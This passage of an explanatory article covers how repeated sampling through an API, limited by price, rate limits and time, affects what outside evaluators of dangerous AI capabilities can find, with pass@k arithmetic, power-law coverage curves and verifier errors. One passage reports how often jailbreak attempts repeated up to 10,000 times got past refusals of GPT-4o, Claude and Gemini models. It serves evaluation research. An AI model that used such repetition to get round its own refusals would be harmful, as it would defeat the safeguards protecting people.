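# Repeated sampling through an API: how budgets and rate limits bound what outside evaluators can find

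## What repeated sampling can show an outside evaluator

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same task many times and checking whether any try succeeds. It works because a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can give different answers to the same question. A model that fails a task may solve it on a later try, with no change to the model or the wording, so the chance of at least one success rises with the number of tries. A test's results therefore depend in part on how many tries the tester could afford.

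This most affects external evaluators, who do not work for the company that built the model. They may be government institutes, commercial testing firms or individual researchers. Most of them reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model on the company's servers and receive text back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) calls this black-box access, meaning that the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs but cannot examine its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal states. The company sets the price of each call and the number of calls it will accept, which limits how much repeated sampling an external evaluator can do.

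Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities try to bring out the most that a model can do, an effort they call elicitation. They want to avoid false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists and the test misses it. Stopping after too few attempts is one of the easiest ways to get a false negative.

### Why the same prompt can fail and then succeed

A language model builds its output from tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, and that token joins the text on which the next step depends. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this draw as the ordinary reason why ChatGPT answers the same question differently on different occasions. In the notation of *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*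 (2026), the probability that a prompt x leads to an answer y is a product with one factor for each token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so an early draw can commit the rest of the answer to one approach. If a solution to a geometry problem opens with coordinates, the later tokens will most likely continue with them, even if that approach fails. The next attempt may open with similar triangles and solve the problem in five lines.

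In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw already found by hand in the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. Heelan sent about 3,300 lines of the relevant code to o3 through the ordinary API, with no extra tools, and ran the same prompt 100 times. Eight runs found the flaw, 66 reported no bug, and most of the others described bugs that did not exist. Anyone who had run the prompt only once would very probably have concluded that o3 could not find the flaw.

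Each of those runs is an attempt, or sample. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line. One of its attempts can last for hours, and the full record of that attempt is a trajectory. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a set of unit tests, an answer key, or a person like Heelan who already knows where the flaw is. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls an attempt a trial and a verifier a grader, and also calls a trajectory a transcript.

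### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, provided that no attempt influences another. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds. The standard name for the chance of this is pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, p. This excludes methods in which a model repairs its last program after reading the error message, and attackers who reword a request after each refusal.

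A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the pass@k values of its tasks. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model solves one task in 20% of attempts and never solves another. Its pass@10 is 89% on the first task and 0% on the second, for a mean of 45%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 10% would give 65%.

Coverage is the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, so its expected value after k attempts is pass@k. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. Readers cannot interpret this coverage figure without knowing how many attempts the model made. On a different set of tests, Irregular reports an average success rate of 59%, which is a rough guide to how often a single attempt succeeds.

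The table compares a task that a model solves once in a thousand attempts on average (p = 0.1%) with a task where p = 1%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who stops at ten attempts will see only failures 99% of the time, and will nearly always report, wrongly, that the model cannot do the task. Even 1,000 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, the chance that all k attempts fail is close to e^(−pk), which equals 1/e, or about 37%, when k is 1/p.

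The value of p depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the tools, and better elicitation can raise it. Heelan ran a second experiment with the same model and flaw, but put about 12,000 lines of code into the prompt, up from 3,300 in the first. o3 found the known flaw in one run out of 100. If the success rate is about 8% with the shorter prompt and 1% with the longer one, an evaluator needs nine attempts with the shorter prompt for a better than even chance of success, and 69 with the longer one. An evaluator with little money may do better to spend an afternoon improving a poor prompt than to buy more attempts with it.

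Ten attempts is a realistic number for a serious test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the best-resourced external evaluators, and for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it ran five attempts per task on its harder hacking challenges and ten on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of the ten attempts, the first model to do so. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have failed 70% of the time, and five attempts would all have failed about one time in six. AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, that many evaluations still allow a model one submission and a modest number of tokens, so a low score may reflect the test more than the model.

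When a model usually succeeds at a task, a few attempts are enough to show that it can do it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into a harder simulated network in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs of the newer model in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but one would have been enough to show that it could be done. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which is much harder to interpret, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 12 times in a row more often than not.

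A long run of failures can also come from a faulty test. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over 100 attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. It recommends keeping a reference solution, a known answer that passes the verifier, to prove that the task is solvable. This helps with debugging but doesn't establish what the model can do. In Heelan's test, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw in 100 runs, even though o3 had shown that the task was solvable. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 runs 37% of the time.

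### When a rare success matters

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) treats pass@k as a test of whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all. Whether a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples matters depends mostly on whether someone can recognise it.

Sometimes a machine can. In programming and formal proof, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, observed, automatic checks turn higher coverage directly into better performance, because software can throw away the failures. The search for security flaws can work the same way. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe about a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen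 findings, the most serious of them a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand. A tool that detects memory errors as a program runs told real bugs from imaginary ones, so the failed runs cost money and almost no human attention. (Anthropic's team pointed each agent at a different file, which means that the runs were not identical attempts and the formula fits them only loosely.)

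Without such a tool, people have to sort the true reports from the false ones. In Heelan's larger experiment, one of the other runs described a genuine flaw that nobody had known about. Heelan estimated that there was about one true report for every 50 false ones. An expert might find it worthwhile to check 50 reports for a serious flaw in Linux, but a beginner could not tell which report to believe.

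Rare successes also matter when very many people will try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. An output with a one-in-a-million chance per query has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but a 63% chance of appearing in a million. Real users do not all send the same prompt, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability and multiply together the chances that each one fails to produce the output, but the effect of scale is the same. When even one instance of a harm is too many, an evaluator has reason to care about a p far too small for any single user to notice.

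By contrast, a user who asks once at p = 0.1% gets a wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Asking again, even a hundred times, doesn't help if the user cannot tell which answer is right. An evaluator can easily overlook this because they have an answer key to check against, while the user would have to recognise the right answer without one.

People who depend on a system every day need a different measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three attempts without a failure only 42% of the time. The choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model and an Opus model attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. Gemini solved 19 of the tasks at least once and Opus solved 17, so Gemini leads on pass@8, by 76% to 68%. But Opus solved six tasks all eight times,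 while Gemini did not do so for any task. A bank would therefore want Opus, but an evaluator who asks what a patient criminal could extract, given a way to check the results, should look at pass@8.

### What limits the number of attempts

An evaluator with unlimited access could run 5,000 attempts at every task and would be unlikely to miss an outcome with p = 0.1%. Price is the first obstacle, because companies usually charge per token and a long agent attempt uses many tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million in each run of The Last Ones. Companies also impose rate limits, which restrict an account's requests or tokens per minute, and spend caps, which limit its bill for a calendar month. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on a public product can keep an evaluator from collecting enough results for statistical significance.

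Rate limits restrict evaluators most when time is short. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, another external evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If one agent attempt takes five hours, a thousand attempts in sequence take about 208 days. Running them in parallel takes less time, but the rate limit caps how many can run at once.

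The last constraint concerns decoding settings, which govern how software picks each token. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Charnock and colleagues class the freedom to change the sampling method as grey-box access, which is deeper than most external evaluators receive. If the company fixes these settings, an evaluator can measure p only under them and cannot find out whether the model would succeed more often under others.

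## Know how coverage grows with the number of attempts

As the number of attempts increases, coverage of a whole benchmark usually grows far more slowly than the chance of success on a single task. Each doubling of the attempts typically adds a few percentage points, and this growth can continue for thousands of attempts. An evaluator who has paid for ten attempts per task needs to know why coverage grows slowly to estimate what a hundred would add.

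### The first long curves

Brown and colleagues published the standard measurements in 2024. They worked mostly with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (harder maths), MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify) and CodeContests (competitive programming). Each set had between 128 and 140 problems. They also used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real issues from GitHub projects. Each attempt there was a full agent run, and they stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money.

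| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

Gemma's 300-fold gain brought it to only ten problems solved, or 7.1% of 140. The Pythia figure probably includes some lucky guesses, because the verifier checked only the final answer. The DeepSeek result is harder to discount, because repeated attempts took a weaker model past the best system of the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by the stronger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same agent software, solved 24.0%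 for $39 and 26.7% for $51.

All these models are now far behind the frontier, but the shape of their curves is still instructive. From one attempt to 250, DeepSeek's coverage rose by about five percentage points per doubling. Brown and colleagues found similar, nearly straight lines for Llama and Gemma models when they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts. To describe the curves they fitted

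log c ≈ a k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where c is coverage, and a and b are constants chosen separately for each model and benchmark. Both are negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. The formula followed most of the curves closely, but it fitted badly on MiniF2F-MATH, most visibly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Brown and colleagues concede that it is less exact than the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its training.

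They also noticed that the coverage curves for models from one family have a similar S shape but are shifted sideways. If a small model needs 100 times as many attempts as its larger sibling to reach 10% coverage, it also needs roughly 100 times as many to reach 50%.

### Why the average improves so slowly

If every issue in SWE-bench Lite had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues. DeepSeek actually solved 29.6% with five attempts and needed 250 to reach 56%.

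Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain this gap. On one task, the chance of failure after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. Brown's formula describes a power law, in which −log c shrinks by the same factor each time k is multiplied by ten. When coverage is high, −log c is almost the same as the unsolved share, 1 − c (at 90% coverage, they are 0.105 and 0.100). A power law falls much more slowly than an exponential, yet the benchmark's unsolved share is an average of these exponentials across tasks.

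How coverage grows depends on how p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, varies from task to task. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved any task whose p is well above 1/k and failed any task whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k. After 1,000 attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those the model solves less than once in a thousand tries. Going to 10,000 attempts solves most of the tasks with p between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000, so the gain depends on how many tasks are in that range. If the number of tasks below a given p halves with each tenfold drop in p, each tenfold increase in attempts will halve the unsolved share.

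Schaeffer and colleagues proved a precise version of this. If the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like C p^(b−1), for constants C and b above zero, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. (Here b is positive, and the minus sign stands outside it.) The converse also holds under mild conditions: a benchmark can follow a power law with exponent b only if its tasks have this density near zero. The easy tasks affect the start of the curve but have no influence on its long-run slope.

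The exponents they fitted to Brown's data on MATH range from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.37 for the largest (12 billion). A pure sideways shift would leave the exponent unchanged, so the curves within a family are not exactly parallel. The larger Pythia models start ahead and gain more from each extra attempt. The fits are rough at the low end. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve gives 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000, while the measured values are 0.27% and 57%.

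### A worked example with the Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies across tasks. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. A small α puts many tasks near p = 0, and a small β puts many near p = 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To find the expected unsolved share after k attempts, average the failure chance (1 − p)^k over this density:

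unsolved(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The factor (1 − p)^k merges with (1 − p)^(β−1), so the integral has the same form as before with β + k in place of β. It equals B(α, β+k)/B(α, β). Written out in gamma functions, with the two copies of Γ(α) cancelling, this is

unsolved(k) = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α+β+k))

For large k the ratio Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) approaches k^(−α), which leaves a power law:

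unsolved(k) ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

The simplest case to check is α = β = 1, where p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The exact formula then reduces to 1/(k + 1), so a tenth of the tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts per task, and a hundredth after 99.

Real benchmarks have been harder than that. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the average success rate, which is also pass@1, is α/(α+β), or 23%. The table gives coverage for such a benchmark up to 10,000 attempts. Its last column shows what coverage would be if every task had p = 23%.

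| Attempts per task | Coverage | Still unsolved | Average p of the unsolved tasks | Unsolved if every task had p = 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 77% | 13% | 77% |
| 10 | 56% | 44% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 100 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0.3% | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase cuts the unsolved share almost exactly in half, because 10^(−0.3) is 0.50. The fourth column shows why. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Bang for the Buck* that failures change the mix of tasks that remain. Among tasks still unsolved after k attempts each, the success probability p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + k, so its average is α/(α+β+k). The first attempt solves 23% of the tasks, but the 101st solves only 0.3% of those still unsolved, because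 the easier ones have already been solved.

For an evaluator, the number of attempts needed to halve the unsolved share matters more than the exponent itself. According to *When More Sampling Hurts*, if the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is about ten times as many at α = 0.3, six or seven times at 0.37 (the largest Pythia model), and about 36 times at 0.19 (the smallest). Doubling the number of attempts at α = 0.3 reduces the unsolved share by only 19%. In the example, going from 100 attempts to 200 would raise coverage from 77.5% to about 82%.

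An evaluator can solve more tasks on the same budget by trying each task once, dropping those the model solves, and repeating with the rest. Meir and colleagues prove that this method solves the most tasks, on average, when the evaluator does not know in advance which tasks are hard. In the example, it would match the coverage of 100 attempts per task with an average of about 32. But it yields only one success per solved task, which makes it harder to tell a task with p = 20% from one with p = 80%.

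At the largest numbers of attempts, the measured curve also depends on very few tasks. On a benchmark of 128 tasks, an unsolved share of 5.7% is about seven tasks. Whether the next tenfold increase in attempts solves two of them or five is weak evidence about the true exponent.

### What breaks the power law

A power law holds only if the task set includes ever harder tasks and the model can eventually solve all of them.

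If a share z of the tasks is impossible, meaning that p is exactly zero, the unsolved share can never fall below z, and the curve flattens as it approaches z. If 5% of the tasks are impossible and the rest follow the example above, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cuts the unsolved share from 15.7% to 10.4%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. An evaluator who sees such a curve may conclude that the model has nearly reached its limit, when more attempts would still solve half of the remaining tasks.

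Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem in their sample except one, which it failed 10,000 times. The answer key for that problem turned out to be wrong. On CodeContests, all eight Pythia models scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

Even 10,000 failures do not prove that p is zero, since a task with p = 1 in 100,000 would fail that many attempts in a row about 90% of the time. A model that gives every token some probability can in principle produce any solution that fits within the length limit, but decoding settings can rule some solutions out. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the model could not produce any solution that needed a discarded token.

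At the other extreme, if no task has p near zero, coverage approaches 100% faster than any power law. When even the hardest task has p = 1%, 1,000 attempts leave less than 0.005% of the tasks unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a case in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusal of harmful requests. The attackers tried each of 159 requests up to 10,000 times. Success against GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models followed power laws, with exponents between 0.26 and 0.49 for text attacks. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded for every request within 10,000 attempts, so it had no tail of very hard requests, and its curve showed no power law.

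Strong models produce the same effect on easy benchmarks. Meir and colleagues used a commercial API to give three models 100 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. They measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b solved almost all the problems in the first few rounds, leaving too few unsolved to estimate an exponent.

It is less clear why so many benchmarks have the right density near zero to produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures: designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about a benchmark when it shows an interesting pattern. If either is right, a new set of tasks may not follow a power law. An evaluator who builds 20 hacking challenges of similar difficulty has no reason to expect one.

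### Levi's model and the question of correlated attempts

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived much the same curve a few months before Schaeffer and colleagues, from a different starting point. Levi imagines a model that has memorised the right answer to every question but sometimes fails to retrieve it, for instance because it makes a mistake in one of the steps that lead there. Each question has its own chance of failure, drawn from a Beta distribution. Averaging over the questions gives the formula above with the parameters swapped, because Levi's p is the chance of failure. Levi's β therefore corresponds to α in this section.

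That parameter is about 0.35 when fitted to Brown's curves, close to the values from Schaeffer and from Meir. The other parameter lies between 2 and 20, which implies average success rates of roughly 2% to 15%. Levi also multiplies the formula by a constant, 𝒜, the highest coverage the model can reach. This allows for impossible tasks but adds another free parameter, and a curve that stops at 10,000 attempts may not be enough to estimate it.

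Levi then offers a second version with a quite different cause. Here every question has the same chance of failure, but the attempts are correlated, so each new one adds less than the one before. Levi replaces k with an effective number of attempts:

k_eff = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

When κ is 0, all attempts count fully. When κ is 0.5, 10,000 attempts count as about 199 independent ones. When κ is 1, k_eff grows like the logarithm of k, and the failure rate p^(k_eff) becomes a power law. With κ = 1 and a failure chance of 74% on every question, the unsolved share is 21% after 100 attempts and 5.2% after 10,000, compared with 22.5% and 5.7% in the Beta example. Assuming varied tasks with independent attempts therefore gives nearly the same curve as assuming identical tasks with correlated attempts, and Levi reports that both versions describe Brown's data well.

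We therefore cannot determine which cause is at work from a benchmark's average coverage. Success counts for each task can help, since under the second version all tasks should have similar counts. But in Brown's data, some GSM8K and MATH problems are solved on nearly every attempt and others on fewer than one in a hundred, which favours Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

Brown and colleagues also plot the curve for each problem separately and find the expected exponential decline. This is weaker evidence that the attempts are independent than it looks, because their estimate for each problem depends only on how many attempts succeeded and produces a nearly exponential curve whatever the order of successes and failures. The procedure is better evidence, since they started every attempt afresh from the same kind of prompt and no attempt had access to another.

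An evaluator who works through an API has less control over whether attempts are independent. If attempts share hidden state, such as a cached answer, coverage will fall below the curve for independent attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* reports the same effect for correlated samples in general. More attempts eventually solve a hard task, but when attempts are correlated, the evaluator needs to vary them, for example by rewording the prompt.

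### Curves for models of 2025 and 2026

Better training might make the curve steeper. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) shows this in a simplified setting, where a linear model learns from noisy examples. As the training data grow, the exponent rises until it reaches a limit set by the tasks, after which extra attempts help more than extra training. The rise in exponents from the smallest Pythia model to the largest is consistent with this result, although those models differ in size and Levi's theory concerns the amount of data.

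Many recent models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to sampled problems. Its effect on coverage is less predictable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 maths problems and compared them with the originals at up to 1,024 attempts. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths, which means the trained model was more likely to succeed on a single attempt but solved fewer of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

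The expected score at one attempt can rise while the score at 1,024 falls, because the two are sensitive to changes in different tasks. Raising one task's p from 50% to 90% adds 0.4 of a task to the expected score at one attempt and practically nothing at 1,024. Lowering another task's p from 1% to 0.001% subtracts almost nothing at one attempt but nearly a whole task at 1,024. Training may cause this by narrowing the range of strategies a model tries. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, and the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If training makes a model abandon a strategy that only a few tasks need, p on those tasks drops towards zero.

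Training doesn't always reduce coverage. On BoxNet, a reasoning task on which the original Qwen rarely succeeded, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The training data also mattered, as Qwen's coverage on CodeContests moved in opposite directions after training on maths alone and after training on maths and code.

Other studies are similarly divided. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) calls the decline coverage shrinkage and describes it as a frequent side effect of training models to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 maths competition at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all among the original 23. By contrast, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning kept a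 7-billion-parameter model about 10% ahead of its starting point at every k up to 1,024. That test used programming problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely, and the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger one. A ranking of models at one attempt may therefore not hold at a thousand.

All of these newer curves come from open-weight models. Few published curves go beyond a few dozen attempts on a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through an API. The jailbreak data on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are an exception, but they cover models from 2024 and measure how often refusals fail, not the ability to solve hard tasks.

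*FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal proofs in algebra, reports results for up to 64 attempts, the most of any recent example here. On its easier set, FATE-M, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 11.6% at one attempt to 45.3% at 64, and each doubling added between 4.7 and 6.4 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8% to 40%. Brown and colleagues saw the same steady climb in much weaker models, and here it had barely slowed by 64 attempts. On the harder set, FATE-H, both models scored zero throughout. If p had been 1% on every problem, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded, so p must have been far lower on most of them.

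More often, the curve stops after only a few attempts. *FrontierCS* (2025), a benchmark of computer science problems, reports five attempts on its research problems. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro all had a pass@1 of 57%. If every problem had been equally hard, all three would have reached about 99% at five attempts. They reached 76%, 84% and 82% respectively, so the effect of uneven difficulty already shows at k = 5. The percentages are consistent with a set of 49 problems, in which case the highest and lowest scores differ by only four problems. Five attempts also don't show how the three models would compare at a thousand.

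An evaluator who needs to know coverage at a large number of attempts must either pay for those attempts or extrapolate from fewer. Kazdan and colleagues predict pass@10,000 from dozens to hundreds of samples. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) reports that a fixed number of attempts per task only partly determines pass@k at larger k, no matter how many tasks the benchmark has.

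## Decide what counts as a success

An evaluator can compare a score at ten attempts with one at 10,000 only if a success means the same thing in both. Often it doesn't, because rare accidents become likely as attempts add up. The model may guess the right answer, or the verifier may accept a wrong one, and the evaluator then records a success on a task the model cannot really do.

### How accidents add up

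Many studies use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks such a number at random is right 0.1% of the time. If it makes 1,000 guesses at each problem, the formula for pass@k gives

pass@1,000 = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

On multiple-choice questions with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

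A language model can guess better than this, because the wording of a problem rules out many answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers between them. Within 8,192 attempts, the model solved every question at least once. Picking at random from those 30 answers would find the right one within 100 attempts 97% of the time.

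Verifier errors add up in the same way. If a verifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of bad attempts, 1,000 bad attempts will produce at least one false pass 63% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 or less. Reading the few attempts that passed takes far less work than confirming such a low rate by experiment, which would require about 60,000 bad attempts without a single false pass for 95% confidence.

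A verifier that rejects correct answers does less damage, since it only lowers p, and further attempts can make up for it. Brown and colleagues found this fault in CodeContests, where the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check failed solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In some cases this happened because a problem allows several outputs and its tests accept only one. Unstable tests can wrongly accept a solution as well as wrongly reject one. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same solution, so each new attempt was also another chance to pass by luck. Coverage stayed similar when Brown and colleagues left those problems out.

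### What weak tests let through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often unit tests accept wrong programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that come with a few tests each and for which other researchers had already written much larger test suites. They used the original tests as the verifier and the larger suites as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones was a false positive. They collected at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

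HumanEval's original tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. Another model's program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false positives than stronger ones, mostly on tasks with poor tests.

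To see why this limits resampling, imagine a user who keeps sampling until a program passes. If a task has success rate p and its tests accept a share f of wrong programs, the chance that the accepted program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so a bigger budget cannot raise the result. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval by treating 58% of tasks as easy, with p = 87%, and the rest as hard, with p = 13%. With f at 25%, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Over all tasks, unlimited resampling raises the user's success rate from 56% to 72%. If a stronger model scores above 72% in a single attempt, Llama 3.1 8B cannot match it by resampling against these tests.

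The same figures give three different results for ten attempts at a hard task:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Do the tests accept at least one program? | 99% |
| Is at least one program correct? | 75% |
| Is the first accepted program correct? | 37% |

An evaluator who relies on the original tests would report 99% coverage, although the true figure is 75%. A user who takes the first program that passes should expect 37%.

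False positives can also cause harm, such as a hidden bug in working software. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. When they gave the harm more weight, the best number of attempts was often zero. Easy tasks pass early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

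### Finding a correct answer and selecting it

A problem counts towards coverage if any attempt at it is correct, but a user still has to work out which answer is the correct one. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer to maths problems: the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by those ratings. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose to 98.4%, but the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

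Majority voting cannot find rare answers. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts and its most common wrong answer in 20%, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. A model that judges each answer separately can do better, but it must be extremely accurate. Suppose a judge approves 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts will yield about one approved right answer and ten approved wrong ones. Selection works only when the judge's false acceptance rate is well below p. Newer judges are probably better than Brown's 2024 reward model, but the same limit applies to them.

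Few users have a verifier that good. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers on checking model outputs and found only eight in which the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. All eight used proof checkers for mathematics. The others relied mainly on unit tests or on a model as judge. Programmers can write tests, but they seldom have a thorough set before the code is written.

An intruder can tell which attempt worked because it gets them into the network. An agent that can check its answers against its environment has a similar advantage. For hacking, then, coverage at large k is a fair guide to what a patient attacker could achieve. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure may have to carry it out to learn whether it works, and could not do that for a thousand versions. In that case, the evaluator should report both coverage and how often a realistic user would select a correct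 answer.

### Do base models really solve more problems?

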